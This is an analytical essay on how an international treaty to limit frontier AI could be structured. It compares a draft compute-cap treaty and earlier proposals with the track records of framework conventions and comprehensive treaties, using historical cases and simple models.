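training time = size of run ÷ (number of chips × calculations per chip per second)

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. Sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which makes secret training slow. But if training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, two years later the same chips could match the 10²⁴ FLOP model in under three months.

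Governments would have 120 days to find and register all these clusters. That deadline looks unrealistic because the draft's appendix allows up to two years to find the smallest ones. Inspectors would monitor chip factories and check how owners use their chips, with cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared computations. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

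### A council of two

Under the draft, China and the United States would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. Other parties could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them, and they would take effect without ratification. In return, the other parties could keep buying AI chips and running large clusters, which the draft would deny to countries outside the treaty.

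Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the government concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval would require consensus, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a three-quarters vote to stop one. The council would also need consensus to find that either country had broken the rules. To monitor these two countries, the draft relies mainly on permanent inspectors at declared sites and on each side's intelligence services.

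As a last resort, parties could use sabotage or military force against facilities developing superintelligence, including those in countries outside the treaty. Parties would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but this promise would not bind countries that hadn't joined.

The limits could change quickly. The technical body could revise the training thresholds, the size of a monitored cluster and the boundaries of restricted research, but either council member, China or the United States, could veto a revision. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general could change the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the change would lapse unless the council approved it. By comparison, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention needed twenty months to add new nerve agents to their lists.

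### How much of it is really one text

| Subject | In the articles | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The numerical limits | How inspectors monitor permitted runs, and which methods developers may use |
| Chips | The 16-chip limit and registration deadlines | The precise definition of an AI chip |
| Chip factories | A duty to accept monitoring | Which factories it covers and how it works |
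| Chip use | Continuous checks at declared sites | The choice of methods |
| Research | Four restricted categories | Which research governments must ban and which they must only monitor |

The draft leaves some of these points to annexes not yet written and the others to the technical body. It also has no article on ratification or entry into force, although its deadlines run from the day it takes effect.

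Scher and colleagues expect that in practice "different aspects to likely be covered by different agreements". They note that nuclear law also developed in separate pieces. A conference approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to large cuts in their arsenals. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses, kept in to make the text more concrete.

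The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of its inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for additional agreements that let inspectors look for undeclared material. Villalobos and Maas cite the treaty as an example of how firmly narrow treaties can be enforced, but its enforcement also depended on later agreements. It differed from a typical framework because states had already agreed in the treaty to accept inspections and postponed only the question of how they would work.

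### Two earlier drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier and would have regulated any system above 10²¹. The parties would review the upper limit at least once a year, but they would only promise to negotiate "in good faith" on an inspection protocol and an agency to enforce the limits. This reverses the order of most framework conventions, which create institutions first and leave the limits for later. The treaty would have entered into force after only two ratifications, even if neither country had a leading AI developer.

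*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a milder "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but only under regular audits, and governments would have to stop the work if auditors found an unacceptable risk. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and carry out the most sensitive tests. The paper gives no figure for the threshold, but the proposals it reviews start regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

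This treaty would require less of governments, but it would depend on tests that don't yet work well enough. The UK's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Countries would also have to trust the findings of a rival's institute.

The same review's discussion of framework conventions mostly summarises the case made by Villalobos and Maas. The review also covers researchers who think any treaty is unrealistic for now and would rather strengthen existing institutions and voluntary standards. Scholefield and colleagues choose a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders, which is a reason for binding rules, but a framework convention would also be binding.

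### The case for one text

None of the three drafts fully argues for putting everything into one treaty, but their reasoning suggests an argument with four premises: the danger is near, partial rules would still allow a race, restraint must be verified from the first day, and countries must trade their concessions together.

**The danger is near.** Scher and colleagues cite expert forecasts from 2025 that AI would automate AI research between 2028 and 2033, after which it might far surpass humans within months or a few years. If that is right, governments don't have a decade to add protocols to a convention. But they also don't have time for a negotiation as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which took twelve years. A short agreement that two governments could sign within months might do more good. A finished draft would save time on writing, but bargaining causes most of the delay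 in treaty talks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that the 2025 draft builds on, for arguing much more fully that superintelligence is dangerous than that a treaty is the best remedy or that countries must adopt one now.

The draft could also come too late. It controls training and mostly leaves people free to use existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable in 2025 because those models did not seem able to help much in building superintelligence. They accept that once a model can, governments would also have to control its use, which is harder to monitor than training.

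**Partial rules let companies keep racing.** If governments limit only computation, companies can improve their methods, and if they limit only research, companies can use more chips. The drafters estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This is a good argument for bringing all the rules into force together, but separate treaties with the same starting date could do that too. Partial rules can also be useful. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which were hard to detect, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of those. The drafters would reply that the world could survive some further nuclear tests but perhaps not a single superintelligence, which is convincing only if the danger is as great as they believe.

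**Restraint needs verification from the first day.** Neither China nor the United States would stop if it suspected the other of continuing in secret, and chips become harder to trace as they spread. Smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. But some of the necessary tools don't exist. Scher and colleagues thought secure monitoring devices built into chips were two to five years away. They also admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could break the research ban unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which starts from their draft, leaves open which research governments should prohibit.

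If countries accepted no limits until they could verify all of them, they might wait years. Large data centres are much easier to check than small ones, because satellites can see them and they use as much power as a small city. Most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so an early treaty that covered only the largest could still be useful.

**Countries must trade their concessions together.** The United States would give up its lead in AI, and the United States and China would open sensitive sites to each other's inspectors. Neither would want to go first. But tying everything together lets one dispute hold up the rest, as farm tariffs did in the Doha trade talks. Taiwan's status is an obvious candidate for such a dispute, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as an ordinary party. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear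 weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Countries could also disagree about when the limits should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) found that none of the comparable weapons and environmental treaties it examined set conditions for ending the whole treaty.

### The political change the drafters assume

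Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* introduces an earlier version of the agreement, meant for a world whose leaders "have woken up" to the danger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that a near miss, a surge of public support or better understanding among policymakers could bring this about. Scholefield and colleagues think people may respond only to actual harm, so they want companies to report AI incidents.

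MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the full agreement in one step. In the path it sketches, China and the United States would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on power grids. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs, and would negotiate limits only after that. This approach weakens the case for trading every concession at once. It resembles the framework method, except that the early steps would not need a treaty.

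The two governments may have begun to take such steps. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 20 November, a day after meeting President Xi, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. A few days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that AI could come to threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing development. Leaders in both countries now discuss the danger more openly than they did when the draft came out, but neither government has proposed a limit on training.

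## What the cases show about speed and depth

Supporters of a framework convention for AI expect governments to agree on it quickly, while supporters of a detailed treaty expect it to bring about more change. The earlier treaties support each side less than it might hope. In the table, a specific duty again means one that deals with the problem itself and that an outsider could check. Both figures for years count from the calendar year in which talks began, ignoring months.

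| Regime | Talks began | First text adopted | First specific duty in force | Years to text / to duty | Major states outside | Main way of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (framework) | 1982 | 1985 | 1989 | 3 / 7 | China until 1991, India until 1992, now none | Tighter limits without ratification |
| European air pollution (framework) | 1978 | 1979 | 1987 | 1 / 9 | United Kingdom, for the first sulphur limits | New protocols |
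| Climate (framework) | 1991 | 1992 | 2005 | 1 / 14 | United States, while China had no limits | New treaties and decisions, by consensus |
| Biodiversity (framework) | 1988 | 1992 | 2003 | 4 / 15 | United States, plus Argentina, Australia and Canada for the first protocol | New protocols, voluntary targets |
| Conventional weapons (umbrella with three protocols) | 1979 | 1980 | 1983 | 1 / 4 | United States until 1995 | New protocols, by consensus |
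| Tobacco (hybrid) | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 | 3 / 5 | United States, Indonesia | Non-binding guidelines |
| Law of the sea (comprehensive) | 1973 | 1982 | 1994 | 9 / 21 | United States | Further agreements, outside standards |
| Chemical weapons (comprehensive) | 1980 | 1992 | 1997 | 12 / 17 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Changes to lists without ratification |
| AI and human rights (framework) | 2022 | 2024 | None yet | 2 / – | China, and the United States has only signed | Amendments that every party must accept |

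### Signature or first duty

Governments took about two years on average to adopt the first text of the four older frameworks, and more than ten for the two comprehensive treaties. Bringing the first specific duty into force took about eleven years in total on average for the frameworks, and about nineteen for the comprehensive treaties. The frameworks were nearly five times as fast to reach a first text, but less than twice as fast to reach a specific duty. The whole difference arose before the first text, because both groups then took about nine years on average to bring a specific duty into force.

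The clearest comparison is between climate and chemical weapons. Measured from the start of talks, the climate convention was ready for signature eleven years sooner than the chemical weapons treaty, but its first specific duty came only three years sooner. That three-year lead depends on which date counts as the start of the chemical weapons talks. Counted from 1984, when negotiators began drafting the full treaty, the first specific duty on chemical weapons came after thirteen years, one fewer than for climate. The starting date for tobacco is just as debatable, because WHO's members chose a framework convention in 1996, four years before the formal sessions began.

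The first duties also differ greatly in depth. In 1989 parties to the Montreal Protocol accepted limits on eight chemicals, whereas in 1997 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted a complete ban with inspections. The conventional weapons treaty has the shortest time in the table partly because one of its first protocols banned a weapon that hardly any army had. Measuring the time to the first duty therefore favours any regime that starts with a small one.

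Dates of entry into force also do not always show when states changed their behaviour. Coastal states were claiming 200-mile zones well before the law of the sea convention took effect. Gehring points out that because ratification is slow, parties to environmental treaties often put even far-reaching decisions into declarations and agreed interpretations, which never appear in a list of treaties in force.

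### Why the averages mislead

The averages leave out failures of both approaches. The desertification convention still has no specific duty 32 years after governments adopted it. Including it with the four older frameworks would raise the average wait between first text and first duty from nine years to almost fourteen, and the average would keep rising each year without one. Negotiators of a detailed treaty on business and human rights have worked for twelve years without finishing a text.

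A second problem is that governments don't choose the form of a treaty at random. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* describes research showing that the design of international institutions varies with conditions such as how many states are involved, how much they know and how far they disagree about who should pay. If states choose frameworks mainly for subjects on which they are deadlocked, as Matz-Lück argues, rules on those subjects would come late under any kind of treaty.

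A small invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose easy subjects take five years to regulate and hard ones fifteen, whatever the form of the treaty. States use frameworks for eight hard subjects and two easy ones, and comprehensive treaties for two hard subjects and eight easy ones. The averages are then:

frameworks: (8 × 15 + 2 × 5) ÷ 10 = 13 years

comprehensive treaties: (2 × 15 + 8 × 5) ÷ 10 = 7 years

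Frameworks appear to cost six years, although the form makes no difference at all.

The frameworks have better averages in the real table, so if they did get the harder subjects, they performed even better than those averages suggest. But the comprehensive treaties could have had the harder subjects instead, which would bias the comparison in the frameworks' favor. The law of the sea was hard because it contained so many disputes, and governments chose a single text for that reason. With only six treaties in the two groups, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

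The two treaties that reached a specific duty fastest, on tobacco and conventional weapons, both had rules ready at the start. This fits the hybrid convention that Villalobos and Maas recommend for AI. Selection affects this comparison too, because tested rules for tobacco, and weapons rules that placed little burden on armies, were already available.

Comparing two texts on the same subject, such as landmines, avoids much of the problem. The amended protocol that governments adopted by consensus in 1996 took 31 months to enter into force. The Ottawa ban was stricter and took only 15, but China, Russia and the United States did not join it. Neither text was a comprehensive treaty, so the difference came from who took part and how they made decisions, rather than from a choice between the two main models.

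### High compliance with undemanding rules

In the early 1990s several scholars, among them the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, observed that states comply with most of their treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change. On this view, which its critics call the managerial school, governments should respond with technical help, openness and better ways to settle disputes. If this view is right, it favors framework conventions, most of which provide for reports and meetings but few penalties.

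Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They compared the conclusion to the mistake of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that most treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway.

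They supported this with a model of two countries that agree to lower their tariffs. In simplified form, a country keeps to the agreement if:

D(x) − C(x) ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵖ) × (C(x) − N)

Here x is the size of the tariff cut. C(x) is what a country gains in each period when both comply, D(x) is what it gains in a period when it cheats and the other complies, and N is what it gets with no agreement. After a violation, the other country withdraws cooperation for p periods. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, makes later losses count for less. The left side is the gain from cheating, and the right side is the loss from being caught.

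As tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. In the example of Downs and colleagues, where both tariffs start at 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. An agreement that works well without penalties may therefore fail if its parties try to make it much stricter.

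The evidence on arms control is mixed. The American-Soviet SALT II agreement of 1979 reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides were planning. Later agreements made deep cuts without provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues discount these agreements partly because the Soviet Union was collapsing, which makes it hard to know what the country would have done without them.

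Oil pollution from tankers is a better test because the parties changed the rule and kept the same aim. From 1954 to 1978 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges were between three and thirty times the legal limit. They then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost an owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the threat of detention, but the new rule was also much easier to check, so the case does not fully separate the two effects.

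Their verdict on ozone is more doubtful. They classed the Montreal Protocol as shallow because most of the cuts in CFCs came before governments ratified it, and because an analysis by Murdoch and Sandler suggested that governments had only written down cuts they were already prepared to make. But companies may have acted early because they expected the rules. The verdict also fits the halving agreed in 1987 better than the complete phase-out that followed. And the protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so its later success is consistent with the argument that deep rules need some kind of penalty.

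They are harsher about the Mediterranean, calling its pollution regime an "embarrassing failure". By their account, governments reached consensus by leaving out meaningful restrictions on dumping and any means of enforcement. If that is right, the compulsory first protocol did little to prevent these omissions.

The other regimes show a similar pattern. Countries fully complied with the first European sulphur limits and with Kyoto's limits, which some met without much effort, but compliance with the tobacco convention's more demanding advertising ban was poor. The ban would look like the worst of these rules if judged by compliance alone, although it may have led to more change than the others.

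Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changes in prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they argue that governments know much less about how to produce such changes deliberately.

### What 224 evaluations found

The largest review of treaty effects gives some support to the emphasis on enforcement. Steven Hoffman, who also led the 2019 study of cigarette consumption, worked on it with a team for ten years and published it in 2022 as *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties among 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. About 82 of these reported results in enough detail to combine statistically, according to an interview in Nautilus, and the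 analysis covered 53 treaties.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. For other subjects, including the environment and human rights, Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement was the only design choice the team found that might make treaties more effective. The team also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments considered normal conduct, rather than through slower legal processes. This finding is closer to the managerial school and gives some support to conventions that bring officials together regularly.

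The review does not settle whether a framework or a comprehensive treaty is better. Researchers can evaluate only treaties with usable data, and a single average may hide a few large successes, such as ozone, among many failures. The result on enforcement could also overstate the effect of penalties, because governments may accept them mostly in treaties they already intend to keep. Trade rules are also easier to enforce because a country can raise tariffs against a violator alone, whereas it cannot withhold cleaner air or a thicker ozone layer from a neighbour that breaks the rules.

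Enforcement of trade rules also grew stronger as the rules became deeper. Before 1995 the losing government could block a ruling against it, but under the WTO a ruling stands unless all members agree to reject it. Enforcement later weakened when the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. Governments could then avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

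### A few committed states or all of them

If deep rules are hard to sustain, it may help to begin with the states that want them most. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this possibility in 1996 but said they did not know whether states had to choose between wide membership and strong rules. In 1998 they argued that regimes that start with few members tend to become deeper than those that start with many, because the first members can set a high standard and admit others once they are willing to meet it.

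Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning with eleven states ranked from least to most by how much pollution they want to allow. They choose one limit for everybody by simple majority vote, so the result is the limit the middle state prefers. If all eleven take part, that is the sixth state. If only the five most committed take part, it is the third, and the limit is stricter. Founders can get a stricter limit by leaving reluctant states out, but they lose any cuts those states might have made.

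A framework convention usually follows the opposite strategy: governments invite every state and hope that the reluctant ones will gradually change their minds. George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom called this the transformational model in a 2000 paper of that name. They examined whether environmental regimes that began broad and weak later became deep, and found little evidence that the strategy worked.

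C2ES's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* is more optimistic. It observes that few regimes begin complete and that they generally become broader and deeper as parties gain confidence in each other and in the regime. The ozone regime fits this pattern, but the desertification regime does not. The world trade regime also fits, but its negotiators began with concrete tariff cuts among 23 countries, which is closer to the strategy of starting small. The gradual growth of successful regimes is not evidence that a weak regime will grow.

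Gilligan objects that the small-group strategy assumes every member has the same duty. In most treaties duties differ, as in Kyoto, which set different limits for different countries. If a reluctant state can have a looser limit, adding it to the treaty gives the committed states no reason to loosen theirs. They would prefer it to join, since even a small cut is better than none.

In Gilligan's model, each state wants to pollute at its own preferred level and wants everyone else to pollute nothing. State i's benefit is:

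Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σ xⱼ²

Here xᵢ is the state's own pollution, zᵢ is the level it would choose without a treaty, and the sum covers the pollution of all the other states. One state proposes a separate limit for each member, and each member accepts if the proposal leaves it at least as well off as refusing and waiting for another round of talks. Gilligan works through an example with four states that would each choose a level of 1 and a reluctant fifth that would choose 2.

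| | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the three other committed states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant state makes the limits on the three ordinary members stricter. They benefit when that state cuts its pollution, so the proposer can ask more of them in return. The proposer keeps a little of the gain by polluting slightly more.

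The model's weakness is its assumption that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round. This means no state can stay out and benefit from the others' efforts, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. In the example, the reluctant state would be better off outside a four-state treaty than inside the larger one. Real treaties usually enter into force without some of the states that matter, as Kyoto did without the United States.

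The European sulphur protocols support both sides. Britain refused the flat cut and later accepted a limit of its own, much as Gilligan would predict, but the separate limits seem to have required little extra from governments. Giving each country a separate duty removes one reason for a broad treaty to be shallow, but a reluctant government can still insist on one close to zero.

The choice may also depend on the stage a regime has reached. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups find deep cooperation harder in their first trade agreement, when members' aims differ most, and expect the problem to disappear in follow-up agreements. If this also holds outside trade, a broad convention might be a reasonable place to start, provided a second agreement follows. The climate and biodiversity conventions show that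 follow-up agreements can take a long time.

### Three states, four agreements

A simple example combines these arguments. Three states produce the same pollutant. State A would accept a cut of at most 10 units, B at most 30, and C at most 50. Four agreements are possible.

| Agreement | A | B | C | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One equal duty for all, by consensus | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| A protocol that only B and C join | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
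| A package that pays A to do more | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| A different duty for each state | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |

**The consensus text** depends entirely on A. If A accepts nothing, the total falls to zero, however much B and C want to do. The figure of 30 may also overstate the treaty's effect. Suppose that without any agreement A would cut nothing, B would cut 10 units and C would cut 20. The text then changes only A's behaviour, so it adds only 10 units. On the same assumption, the protocol adds 30 units and the package adds 60.

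The protocol gives a better result than the consensus text only because A is so reluctant. If A would accept 20, an equal duty for all three would also produce 60, and if A would accept more, the broad text would be better. The protocol fails if A can block its adoption, as objectors can under the weapons convention. It can also fail after it takes effect if factories move to A. If A's pollution rises by 30 units, half of what B and C have cut, the result is no better than the consensus text. Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol are meant to prevent this.

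The package requires B and C to cover the cost of the 20 units that A would not cut on its own. They may refuse, or pay for a few years and then stop. A also has a reason to pretend that it would accept less than 10, so that the others pay for more. Paying only A is cheap, but B may then ask for the same treatment. Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that an identical offer to every state wastes money on those that would have complied for less, while separate deals take more work to negotiate. The package is impossible if A wants nothing that the others can give, as seems true of the oil producers in the plastics talks.

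**Different duties** produce, without any payment, the same 90 units as the package, which is the strength of Gilligan's argument. They fail if C's offer of 50 depends on what the others do. C's companies may compete with A's, and its parliament may refuse a cut five times as large as a rival's. If C will go no further than B, the total falls to 70, and if neither will do more than A, it returns to 30. Either form of treaty could produce any of these results, because governments could write different duties or payments into a single text or into a protocol, as they did for ozone.

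## Which structure fits an uncertain and fast-moving risk

Governments negotiating over AI know much less than the three polluting states in the last example, which knew what their pollutant was and how far each would cut it. These governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, when the danger might arrive and which rules would reduce it. Supporters of a framework convention treat this uncertainty as a reason to leave the details until later, but their argument is stronger for some of these disagreements than for others.

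### How dangerous, how soon and which rules

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had contributors from 33 countries. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that some think the result could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

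Forecasts of timing also vary widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) said 2047. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, but a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts answer different questions, and all of them concern abilities rather than harm, but they suggest that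 a treaty that takes ten years could be early by some dates and far too late by others.

Nobody knows which rules would work. Limits on training computation rely on the pattern that more computation has tended to produce more capable models, which may not hold. Testing the models directly is also difficult, because small changes in how testers word a question can change the results considerably. Scholefield and colleagues also summarise the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions well but still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

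The technology also changes quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems' reasoning with unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Solving puzzles is not dangerous in itself, but a treaty that used a score of 50 per cent to define the most advanced systems would have covered no model in March and the leading ones by November. The ozone adjustments of 1990 took effect about eight months after the parties agreed on them.

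A framework convention can organise research, which can reduce uncertainty about how dangerous AI is and which rules work. Research can do much less to predict when a dangerous system will appear. Governments may not find out until the system exists, which is a reason to have some rules in force early.

### The case for settling the details later

In *The Social Control of Technology*, the scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course fairly easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and companies depend on it so heavily that change is slow and expensive. Villalobos and Maas apply this dilemma to AI and conclude that it may be better to leave specific rules to later protocols, when governments will understand the technology better. They also fear that a detailed treaty written under pressure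 would contain rushed compromises.

The Collingridge dilemma only partly supports postponing decisions. Governments that wait will know more but have less power to act on what they know. Collingridge himself recommended favoring decisions that are easy to reverse, rather than postponing them.

*A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, by Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester (December 2006), shows how a framework might deal with a new technology. It argued for a convention on the engineering of materials and devices at an extremely small scale, at a time when regulators did not have enough data to set exposure limits or restrict particular products. Governments would report on their own rules and share research, and a scientific committee modelled on the IPCC would regularly assess the risks. Companies would join a common safety programme supervised by governments. Protocols would follow if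 scientists found risks that needed them.

Abbott and colleagues rejected the idea of leaving the work to a private body, citing ICANN, the organisation that assigns internet addresses. Its founders expected a private body to act faster than one created by treaty. But critics complained that it lacked the legitimacy to make policy, and by 2002 its own board agreed that a purely private organisation would not work.

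Their best argument is that governments need institutions before anything goes wrong, because there won't be time to create them afterwards. This applies at least as well to AI, and it supports signing a convention soon, even a thin one. They also expected nanotechnology to be easier to regulate than climate change, because it was new and rules would not force established industries to change. AI probably had that advantage ten years ago, but companies have now invested too much in it for that to still be true.

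Governments never negotiated the nanotechnology convention. They mostly applied or adapted their existing laws on chemicals and consumer products, and worked through the OECD on common testing methods. No disaster followed, so the lack of a treaty seems to have done little harm so far. But governments could not have known that in 2006, and the outcome is weak evidence of how much harm the same choice would do with AI.

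Villalobos and Maas describe the benefit of waiting as option value, an economic term for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose governments want to control a danger for ten years and have two possible rules. Only one works, each is equally likely to be that one, and research will show which after three years.

| Choice | Expected years with a working rule |
|---|---|
| Adopt one rule now and never change it | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
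| Wait three years, then adopt the right rule | 7 |
| Adopt one rule now and replace it after three years if it is wrong | 0.5 × 3 + 7 = 8.5 |

A rule that governments can replace is better than either waiting or adopting a permanent rule. Between those two, waiting is better unless the research takes more than five years. The advantage of a replaceable rule comes from being able to change it, which both a framework and a detailed treaty with flexible annexes can allow. The example assumes that the wrong rule does no damage and can be replaced without loss. If the wrong rule drove useful research out of a country, for instance, waiting would look better.

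### How hard treaties are to change

The case for a framework therefore depends partly on how rigid detailed treaties are. *Treaty Stasis* (Israel, 2014) describes a paradox in which, up to a point, states become less likely to update a successful treaty the more has changed since they concluded it. Israel, then a lawyer at the US State Department, gives two reasons. Reopening the text lets states renegotiate unrelated provisions, and some states will fail to ratify the result, leaving different countries with different rules. States can also often deal with new developments less formally.

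The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is Israel's main example. An amendment needs acceptance by a majority of the parties, which in 2014 meant 52 countries, and binds only those that accept it. By 1975 states had added three widely accepted treaties, on rescuing astronauts, liability for damage and registering spacecraft. A fifth treaty, on the Moon, had only 13 parties by 2014, none of them among the most active space powers. Since 1979 governments have mostly used non-binding texts. In 1986, for example, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted principles on observing the Earth from satellites.

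Israel doesn't regard this as a failure. The space treaties already have general rules on who owns an object in space and who pays for damage, so two or three countries that want to remove an old satellite can make their own agreement. Sandler, a Harvard researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue but big hurdles loom* (2026), is more critical. Sandler says space is "essentially not governed" at the international level, because the Outer Space Treaty contains only a few general principles and has not kept up with technology. Sandler wants to borrow a method from climate talks to restart discussions.

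The right structure probably depends on the activity. General principles may be enough when the affected countries can settle a matter among themselves, as with an old satellite. They are less useful for AI if one company's system could harm people in countries that had no part in any agreement about it.

*Treaty amendment procedures* surveyed 691 environmental agreements and found that just under half contained rules for amending them. Those treaties had been amended 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the rest. Some of that gap may arise because drafters include amendment rules when they already expect changes. More than half of the procedures let any single party block a change, and only 6 per cent let a majority impose one on every party that stays in the treaty. Such vetoes were more common in treaties that included the United States or Russia. An AI treaty that includes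 the leading powers may therefore be harder to change than one without them.

Rules can also become outdated before they take effect. Favaretto Salvador (2026) describes a warning in legal writing that new technology can make regulations obsolete before they are final. A treaty is especially exposed because ratification adds years before the final text becomes binding.

Frameworks can also be rigid. The climate convention left numerical limits for later but fixed its lists of countries in 1992, and its parties have still not agreed on a general voting rule. Differing reservations can also make a patchwork of protocols even less coherent, a risk for which Villalobos and Maas cite Crootof's *Jurisprudential space junk*. A framework contains less detail that could become obsolete, but its scope and voting rules can be as hard to change as those of any other treaty.

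### What waiting can cost

Option value also depends on being able to recover from a mistake. Governments can repeal an unnecessary rule, but they cannot undo a catastrophe that a rule would have prevented. Before the repeal, companies may have lost money and patients may have waited longer for useful products. Even so, if AI could cause irreversible harm on a large scale, early rules can be worthwhile even when they will probably prove too strict. However, a bad rule can also do lasting damage if it slows safety research or moves development to countries with weaker controls.

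Some officials now want rules much faster than most treaties are made. AFP reported that on 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for an AI risk management framework within a year (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Countries could start with agreed safety measures, a testing system and basic oversight requirements.

A simple calculation compares the two main approaches over 20 years:

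expected years of cover = chance that specific rules take effect × years left when they do

Suppose a single detailed treaty takes eight years and has a 30 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that a framework has an 80 per cent chance of being adopted and that, if it is, a protocol has a 50 per cent chance of taking effect in year seven. These numbers are invented, because too few past treaties exist to estimate them reliably.

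| | Single detailed treaty | Framework, then protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of specific rules | 30% | 80% × 50% = 40% |
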